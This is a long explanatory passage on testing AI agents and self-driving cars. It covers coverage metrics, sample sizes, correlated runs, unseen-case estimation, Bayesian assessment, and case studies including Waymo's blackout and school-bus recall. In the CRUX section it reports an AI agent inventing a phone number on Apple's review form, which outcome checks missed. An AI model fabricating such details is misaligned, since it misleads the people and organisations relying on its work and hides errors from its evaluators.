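The measures were better at recognising variety. Coverage was higher for more widely spread inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and for inputs more evenly balanced between categories in 30 of 33. Ren and colleagues conclude that the measures can help assess simple diversity but do little to help find errors. They did not test surprise adequacy, and the largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for every measure or for the largest current models.

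Neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internal activity. An airline that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually lacks this access, but it can still calculate the coverage of pairs from its own requests and booking records.

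## Working out how many tests are enough

A coverage score gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one, whereas a failure rate depends on how often each occurs. Wiesbrock illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its developer has promised a German customer 90% accuracy, and the customer asks two testers to check. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither has made a mistake in running the tests, but one would accept the classifier and the other would reject it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the customer would actually see

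(4 × 95% + 3 × 85%) / 7 = 90.7%.

### Operating profiles and reweighting

The ratio of cats to dogs is a very simple operating profile. If a test set does not match the profile, the tester can correct the result by weighting each class of situation by its real frequency:

estimated failure rate = Σ π(c) · (failures in class c / tests in class c),

where π(c) is the share of real situations in class c. With this correction, both testers would report 90.7%.

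Reweighting makes the result less precise. The first tester's figure for dogs comes from only 100 pictures, but dogs make up 43% of the profile. The corrected accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures drawn at random. It is therefore only as precise as a random sample of about 340 pictures.

Reweighting also cannot supply results for a class that has no tests. The airline's array of 20 tests leaves 1,060 of the 1,080 full combinations untested, so no set of weights will turn its results into a failure rate. An airline with good logs can avoid this problem by drawing its sample at random from those logs.

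A developer without such logs has to model the profile. A complete model of the airline's domain would need a probability for each of the 1,080 combinations, which nobody could estimate by hand. Wiesbrock proposes specifying only how often each value occurs by itself and how the conditions depend on one another. The frequencies take 20 numbers for the airline, and software then calculates the probability of each combination.

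Suppose 30% of requests concern basic economy tickets and 60% fall under the new rules. If the two were unrelated, 18% of requests would combine them. If the airline had abolished basic economy when it introduced the new rules, none would. Stating that one dependency is enough to fix all four shares: 30% of all requests would be basic economy under the old rules, 10% other fares under the old rules, 60% other fares under the new rules, and 0% basic economy under the new rules.

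Other dependencies are looser. Temperature, for example, tends to follow a curve F(t) over the day. The software looks for the joint distribution q that keeps the stated frequencies of temperatures and times while staying as close as possible to the curve:

minimise Σ |T − F(t)| · q(T, t),

where T is the temperature and t the time. The modeller can then add noise, so that a cold afternoon remains possible. Frequencies of single values are often available from public statistics, such as weather records, which makes this much easier than estimating every combination.

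The dependencies are still largely a matter of judgement. In a demonstration on a railway line with signals, road crossings and traffic, Wiesbrock assumes equal frequencies for much of the traffic and omits that cars tend to slow down near a crossing. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough models worked much better than combinatorial selection, but a rough model can easily be wrong about the combinations that matter most. Developers should compare the model with operating records as soon as they have some.

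### Why some testers want every cell tested

People can have good reasons to want a test in every cell of the domain, even if they accept that such tests give no failure rate.

Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating some tests on risky conditions, because a random sample will probably miss rare cells. The profile may also be wrong or may change, and a cell that looks rare today could become common.

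A failure's frequency also doesn't measure its severity. Suppose one request in 10,000 falls in a combination where the agent always exposes another customer's data, and each such failure does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones. These failures add only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, but they do as much harm as ordinary failures in 10% of requests. The airline should therefore fix a severe failure however rare it is.

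### Sample sizes for a failure rate

If a system fails a share p of situations, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit of p at 95% confidence, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the airline's limit of 1 in 200 takes about 600. A plan that allows a few failures needs more tests.

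| Failures allowed | Tests for a limit of 1% | Tests for a limit of 0.5% | Tests for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 950 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 | 6,290 |
| 3 | 770 | 1,550 | 7,750 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose the airline plans 600 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 950 because another row allows one failure in 950 tests. An agent exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and the probability of accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

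The smallest plan also makes it hard for good systems to pass. With a limit of 1%, a system that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. A developer who believes the system is twice as good as required would want a better chance of passing.

Wiesbrock gives a formula that takes both kinds of error into account. Let p₀ be the limit and p the failure rate that the developer expects. Then

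n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²,

where α is the accepted chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, β is the accepted chance of accepting one that is only at the limit, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For 5% and 20%, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

Many statistics textbooks would use α for the error of accepting a bad system, so it is easy to swap the values of α and β by mistake. With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, this changes the number of tests considerably.

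| | 5% guards against rejecting a good system | 5% guards against accepting a bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | (1.645 × 0.0705 + 0.842 × 0.0995)² / 0.005² | (0.842 × 0.0705 + 1.645 × 0.0995)² / 0.005² |
| Tests | About 1,600 | About 1,990 |
| Most failures allowed | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.5% of the time | 6% | 20% |
| Chance of accepting a system that fails 1% of the time | 19% | 4% |

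Both plans allow 12 failures, but nearly one in five systems that are only at the limit would pass under the smaller plan. A developer might prefer the smaller plan, but someone who has to rely on the system should insist on the larger one.

With the airline's limit of 0.5%, an agent that fails 0.25% of the time would need about 4,000 tests to have an 80% chance of passing. With the 1,000 tests in the airline's budget and one failure allowed, that agent has only a 29% chance. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would pass the same test 74% of the time. The budget is therefore reasonable only if the airline expects its agent to fail several times less often than the limit allows.

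Estimating the rate can take even more tests than checking it against a limit. By another of Wiesbrock's formulas, measuring a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points requires about 4,800 tests.

### Repeated runs are not new situations

These calculations assume independent tests. Running the same request again shows how consistent the agent is, but it reveals little about requests that the airline has not tried. If a team runs n tasks m times each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the results are worth about

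nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests, a formula that *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies to its own repeated trials. The correlation is 1 if every run of a task gives the same result, and 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks.

In their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. If results from runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.8, the 130 runs would provide as much information as 130/4.2, or about 31, independent tests. The accuracy and outcome consistency that Princeton published for GPT-5.5 imply a correlation of roughly two thirds, which would make the runs equivalent to about 35 independent tests. For an agent with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 31 independent tests, but treating all 130 runs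 as independent would give 7.

Running each task more times would add little. As the number of runs per task (m) grows, each task becomes equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 26 tasks and a correlation of 0.8, even unlimited runs would be equivalent to only 32.5 independent tests.

The correlation varies between systems and tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search-enabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the GAIA benchmark, 64 times per question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 and was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time.

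They also show how to divide a fixed budget. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task, then n tasks with T runs each give an average with variance

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

The budget fixes nT, so the second term stays the same however the team divides the budget, while the first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. When tasks differ five times as much as runs do, 100 tasks with four runs each have a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The best plan for estimating a failure rate is therefore to run as many different requests as possible once each, as the airline does with its random sample. The confidence interval that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend earlier in the same paper treats all runs as independent, so it will usually be too narrow.

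Model graders have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. The judgements were so highly correlated that, on one benchmark, ten were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Rerunning the same grader is therefore a poor substitute for getting a person's judgement.

Different requests can also be related. If the airline took all 1,000 requests from one day with a booking outage, many would test the same weakness. Pan and colleagues found this kind of clustering in California's records of disengagements, when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts between December 2017 and November 2019 varied twice as much as independent events would. Its disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the fall was no longer distinguishable from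 zero after Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for the extra variation. The airline should draw its sample from many different days.

### Limits for each group

A system can meet a failure limit on average while exceeding it for one group of people. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. A system fails to detect people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. The requirement should therefore apply to each group separately.

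The airline could have the same problem with languages. Suppose 4% of its requests are in German and the agent fails 5% of them, but only 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 0.2% = 0.39%,

which is below the limit of 0.5%, even though German speakers face ten times the permitted rate.

To check German separately against the same limit, the airline needs at least 600 German requests. A random sample would have to contain about 15,000 requests to include that many, so drawing them directly from the German logs is much less work. Within this group, the other conditions should keep their real proportions. If the airline also wants an overall figure, it can combine the results for each language, weighted by that language's share of real requests.

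Several limits are harder to meet than one. An agent that fails 0.1% of requests in every language has a 55% chance of passing 600 tests without a failure in one language, but only a 9% chance of doing so in all four. Allowing up to two failures in 1,260 tests per language raises the chance of passing in all four to about 57%, but requires 5,040 tests in total. The airline therefore has to choose a small number of groups in advance, based on who could suffer most from a failure and where the agent is likely to be weak.

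Unfamiliar situations should be one of these groups. If they make up 2% of real requests, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20. Even if the agent handles all 20 correctly, its failure rate on unfamiliar situations could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 unfamiliar situations with no failures. The airline can create that many, but the result would then apply only to the kinds of change its evaluators thought of, in the proportions they chose.

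### Estimating how much is still unseen

The airline can use its logs to estimate how often customers will send kinds of request that have not appeared before. Good–Turing estimation, a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If n is the number of logged situations and f₁ the number of kinds seen once, then

share of future situations of unseen kinds ≈ f₁/n.

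If 60 of 2,000 logged situations are of kinds seen only once, about 3% of future situations will be of kinds not in the log.

The estimate works because a situation removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the remaining 1,999 only if that kind appeared once in the log, and the chance of picking such a situation is 60 in 2,000. This assumes that future requests come from the same profile as the logged ones.

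This can set a useful limit on what to expect from an agent. If it fails 20% of requests of unseen kinds, and these make up 3% of all requests, they add 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate, which alone would exceed the airline's limit.

The answer depends on what counts as a kind. If the airline sorts requests by language alone, it will soon have seen every kind. If it counts every distinct wording as a kind, nearly every request will be new. It should separate requests that the agent might handle differently, which again requires judgement.

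Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds that have appeared too rarely for a model to be reliable on them. They define the blind-spot mass as the share of real situations whose kind appears fewer than τ times in the data:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), over all kinds x with Nₙ(x) < τ,

where P(x) is how often kind x occurs in use and Nₙ(x) how often it appears among n examples.

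They tried the measure on two sets of short recordings from wearable motion sensors. One set, from an industry partner, had 1,674 recordings of 12 activities. The other had 1,533 recordings of two people from the public dataset PAMAP2, covering 14 activities. Dividing the PAMAP2 recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity raised the number of kinds from 14 to 78 and increased the blind-spot mass. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a medical database, by diagnosis code. With a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was about 95% both for the hospital data and for a fine division of the industry partner's recordings.

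Pal and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the problem is general. It is weak evidence, because they chose how finely to divide the recordings. For 95% of recordings to belong to kinds with fewer than five examples, they must have used about 400 kinds or more. A coarser division, such as one that grouped all 122 recordings of forward falls together, would have given a lower figure.

They also calculated their results from observed frequencies, although they present the method as Good–Turing estimation. A kind that never appeared has an observed frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the total, and the measure is always zero for a threshold of one. If fᵣ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly r times, a Good–Turing estimate would be

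Bₙ(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ) / n.

Suppose the airline's 2,000 logged requests include 60 kinds seen once, 25 seen twice and 15 seen three times. With a threshold of three, this gives (60 + 50 + 45)/2,000, or 7.8%. Observed frequencies would give only (60 + 50)/2,000, or 5.5%.

The measure is more useful for finding gaps than as a score. In the industry partner's data, with a threshold of 150, forward and backward falls each contributed 7.3 percentage points, so a fall detector company would know what to record next. The airline could list its rarest kinds of request in the same way and decide which need more tests.

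### Very rare failures

Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible number of tests could show that they do. Rabanser and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years.

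In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software in any practical time. They argued that running several independently written programs together did not solve the problem, because nobody could show by experiment that the programs would fail independently at the very low rates required. Littlewood and Strigini, writing the same year, also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the record of improvement during testing, and concluded that combining it all would help, but not enough to show that software met the highest reliability requirements.

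The best-known calculation for self-driving cars comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in 2016. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe it and compare it with their own method. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, it would have to drive

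3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without one. If one occurred, the total would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, by RAND's method.

Driving 275 million miles no longer looks impossible. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its figures for its five largest service areas add up to 271 million. At the pace it had reported earlier, over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

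Proving RAND's claim also requires one unchanged system, unchanged conditions and no deaths, so driving the required distance is not enough. Waymo drove its miles in cities as different as Phoenix and San Francisco, and its software changed over those years. If a company drove 4 million miles a week and replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would cover only 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only an upper limit on the death rate of about nine times the rate for human drivers.

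The same miles provide much stronger evidence about crashes that are less rare. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the crashes were independent and the human benchmark were accurate, the true rate would be at most about 13% of the human rate at 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about Waymo's average record in these cities, but applying it to a new software version requires an argument that the new version is no worse.

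### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on situations where failures are likely. Each failure counts as π(s)/g(s), the situation's probability in real use divided by its probability of being chosen for a test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ π(sᵢ)/g(sᵢ), over all failed tests i.

Suppose the airline's booking tool times out in one request in 1,000, and the agent fails 10% of those requests and no others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 requests would probably contain no failures. If the airline instead makes the tool time out in half of its 2,000 tests, it will see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Random sampling would need about a million requests to be that precise.

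This saving depends on knowing that the agent does not fail elsewhere. The agent failed none of the other 1,000 tests, but this shows only that its failure rate on ordinary requests is below 0.3%, which is 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works best when other evidence rules out failures outside the chosen region.

The estimated failure rate also depends on the profile. If timeouts are twice as common as the airline thinks, the failure rate is twice the estimate, however many tests it runs. For driving, testers usually produce the rare situations in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models, detailed data on the types of failure, or a full statement of what the assessor believed beforehand.

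### Conservative Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine test results with what the assessor already has reason to believe to give a probability that the failure rate is below the limit. This differs from the confidence used so far, which describes how often the test would accept a system that is at the limit.

A standard Bayesian calculation requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few assessors could justify a prior in such detail, and when failures are very rare, the details can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p, and a probability θ that the system already meets the goal. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements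 gives the least favourable result.

After n tests without a failure, the least favourable case is that the system fails at exactly the rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise fails just more often than the limit. For a 95% probability that the rate is within the limit, the first possibility has to become 19 times as likely as the second:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ 19 · (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ, so n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

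Zhao and colleagues set the goal at one hundredth of the human rate of fatal events. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles.

With a limit of 0.5% and a goal of 0.05%, the corresponding numbers for the airline are about 170 and 1,140 tests. An assessor who gives the agent an even chance of meeting the goal needs about 650, close to the 600 that the ordinary method requires. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests, so the airline should ask what that confidence is based on.

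Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems simple enough to verify and on the past performance of similar systems. A car with a separate emergency stop may have such evidence. An airline agent that relies on a supplier's language model usually does not, although a program that blocks any booking change the customer has not confirmed could provide some evidence about that failure. The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, however long the tests go on.

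A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. With 90% prior confidence, showing that a system meets a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles would take about 186 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles. This happens because some of the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs describe a system that is either nearly perfect or worse than the limit. A death is strong evidence against near perfection, so it shifts belief heavily towards the system being worse than the limit.

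Evidence from an older version can help only if the assessor can say how likely the new version is to be no worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the tests to use the same version. Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and with 80% certainty another 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for believing that the new version meets the engineering goal.

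The basic version of the method assumes that every mile or request is an independent test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends it to tests that may be correlated, and identifies cases in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with a few, because a long run of successes may mean only that the tests were too alike.

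The records also need to show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by stopping the car unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, even an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The airline should therefore record whether each failure was a wrong booking, a wrong price or a missed refusal, even if it plans to report only the total.

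## Checking test results against real operation

A failure rate from tests is a prediction about real use that could be wrong. The random sample may come from a quiet month, simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, or the tests may leave out something that matters. The airline has to compare the prediction with what happens in real use, and it can start before the agent changes any bookings on its own.

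### Small trials in real settings

A team can begin by giving an agent a few real tasks and watching closely. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for trials with long tasks in real settings, where people can step in and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. They also introduce CRUX, a project of 17 researchers that plans to publish a new trial every month or two.

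In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers cared less about the code than about the steps around it, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and had a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. Two earlier dry runs, which did not involve Apple's submission process, had exposed faults in the set-up.

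An AI agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

People stepped in five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's requirements or faults in the set-up, such as a software crash. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the researchers had already given it. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. The app still passed the review, so a check on the outcome alone would have missed the false number. The researchers found it only when they went through the logs again.

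A single success proves that the agent can do the task, which was enough for the researchers to warn Apple about automated spam four weeks before they published. But one success is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of passing its one attempt, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be anything above 5%. Kapoor and colleagues add that repeated runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do, so these trials cannot rank agents. A single run may also leave part of the task untested. For example, Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would have answered them.

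CRUX allows human help because it measures the most an agent can do. The airline needs to know what its agent usually does without help. It could have the agent handle 50 real requests while staff approve every change and record each time they step in. Fifty successes would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, so the trial's main benefit is finding conditions that the written domain omits, such as customers who send a photo of their ticket.

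### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow mode, the agent receives real requests and proposes actions, but staff still handle the customers. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 80 of 5,000 requests. Reviewers find that the agent was wrong on 30 of these, the staff were wrong on 20, and both responses were acceptable on the other 30. The agent was therefore wrong on at least 0.6% of the 5,000 requests, slightly above the airline's limit. Reviewers should also read a sample of the requests where the two agreed, because both may have been wrong.

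Shadow mode works less well for a conversation than for a single decision. Once the agent's question differs from the one staff asked, evaluators can't know how the customer would have replied. The agent's transfers also aren't carried out, so the test can't show whether enough people are available to take them.

A staged release lets the agent act for a small share of customers at first. The airline should choose these customers at random, since a release that begins with simple requests in English tests only those. It should also decide beforehand which results would stop the release. A first stage of 300 requests has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure if the agent fails on 1% of requests, but only a 26% chance if it fails on 0.1%. Later stages therefore need monitoring too, especially for problems that appear only when the agent handles most of the traffic.

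### Comparing predicted and observed failures

The airline can also use real cases to check the simulator. Suppose it replays 400 requests from the staged release, including all 40 known failures, using the same version of the agent, a simulated customer and a copy of the booking database. The agent fails 16 of the 40 again, and also fails 4 of the 360 that it handled correctly in real use. Most of the agent's failures in the simulator therefore also occurred in real use, but the simulator did not reproduce 60% of the known failures.

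The team should replay each request several times, because some of the 24 failures may be missing from the simulation by chance. The rest may have something in common, such as customers who change their minds halfway through, which the simulated customers never do. Comparing only the totals could hide this, because the agent could match its real failure rate in the simulator by failing 40 entirely different requests.

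The airline should then compare the failure rates in tests and real operation for each condition. In this example, reviewers have graded 20,000 real requests. The expected failures are the number that would occur if the test failure rates were correct.

| Booking tool | Share of requests in the tests | Share in real use | Failure rate in the tests | Expected failures in real use | Observed failures |
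|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 97.5% | 95% | 0.15% | 28.5 | 27 |
| Timing out | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10 | 11 |
| Returning stale data | 2% | 4% | 1% | 8 | 25 |
| **All requests** | 100% | 100% | 0.19% | 46.5 | 63 |

The agent fails three times as often as expected when the data are stale, even though its overall observed failure rate of 0.32% is within the 0.5% limit. A team that looked only at the total could miss this. If the expected failure rate of 1% with stale data were correct, 25 or more failures would occur by chance only about once in a million times.

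The gap between the two overall rates has two parts:

observed − predicted = Σ (π_real − π_test) · f_test + Σ π_real · (f_real − f_test),

where π is the share of requests in each condition and f the failure rate in it. The first part comes from a wrong operating profile and the second from wrong failure rates. Here they are 0.04 and 0.08 percentage points. Reweighting the old results corrects the first part, but the second calls for better tests of stale data.

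Comparing test results with real operation requires a reliable count of real failures. Complaints undercount them, because a customer who pays a few dollars too much may never notice. People need to grade a random sample of finished requests, including those that seem to have gone well.

### A clinical model in a new hospital

Medical researchers call a similar check external validation. They test a finished prediction model, unchanged, on patients from a different place or time than those its developers used.

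*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked a model's test results against real operation. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, had built the model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

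The researchers measured how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result in Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts would have been correct.

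The pass criterion may explain much of the gap. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80. A model can score well this way by recognising patients who are already ill, which is little use as an early warning. A hospital that wants to rely on such a model should test it on its own past patients and count only warnings that come early enough for doctors to act on.

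### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before it crosses.

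This worked well for several hours. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm. Answers took longer than usual, and some cars waited for them at intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or returning them to their depots.

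Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

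The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), cites reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency believes its records miss many more. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move another car out of the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

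Experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo's cars had a rule to follow at dark traffic signals and could ask a remote assistant when unsure. Testing either provision one car at a time would probably have produced a pass, but the company had not provided for hundreds of cars asking at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

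The airline's own pass criteria have the same gap. Let λ be the number of transfers per hour, s the hours that each one takes and c the number of staff. If λs is greater than c, the queue grows by

λ − c/s

customers per hour. Suppose 20 staff spend six minutes on each customer, so they can help 200 an hour. On a normal afternoon, the agent receives 3,000 requests an hour and transfers 4% of them, or 120. If the booking tool fails for longer than five minutes, the agent must transfer everyone. The queue then grows by 2,800 customers an hour, and after half an hour a new customer has 1,400 people ahead and a wait of seven hours. Yet the scoring table counts every one of these transfers as a pass.

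Testing conversations one at a time would not reveal this problem, because it arises when many requests come in together. The airline needs a test that replays a busy hour with the booking tool switched off, and a pass criterion for the queue, such as 95% of customers reaching a person within ten minutes. If the airline cannot hire enough staff to meet that criterion, the agent needs a fallback that uses no staff time, such as offering to call the customer back once the tool works again.

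Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. A paper from October 2025, two months before the blackout, had already called for robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive. San Francisco's agencies want such requirements to grow with the size of the fleet. This makes sense because a blackout that affects ten times as many cars can produce ten times as many requests.

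Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so its cars have more context and request fewer confirmations. An internal alert flags a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so the company can act sooner. Waymo has also introduced a way to prioritise operational problems and increased training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline, according to SFCTA. At a hearing in March 2026, however, it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity, so outsiders cannot calculate how large an emergency it could handle.

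Fleets share resources besides staff. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). A test of fleet behaviour therefore needs to include battery charge and road space as well as the number of people who can help.

### Waymo and school buses

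US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Any designer of a driverless taxi would foresee this situation, but a software update made Waymo's cars worse at handling it.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's explanation of what went wrong. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly classed them as blocking it.

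Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September and found the first known case through monitoring on 22 September. It distributed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Waymo said it believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of illegal passing in November, after the company said it had updated the software.

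On 12 January 2026, another car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives this preliminary account. The human fallback gave a wrong answer here, while in the blackout it was too slow. An evaluation should therefore use cases with known answers to measure how often the people providing a fallback make mistakes.

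Both investigations of the school-bus problem were still open according to the latest reports. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

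*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but citations miss some cases, including the first known case in September 2025. A count of the stopped school buses the cars had met, with a review of the video from each encounter, would be stronger evidence.

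Waymo and its critics also use different pass criteria. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, so a driverless car could break the law fairly often and still do better than human drivers. Whoever commissions an evaluation should decide in advance whether the system has to follow the rule or only do better than people.

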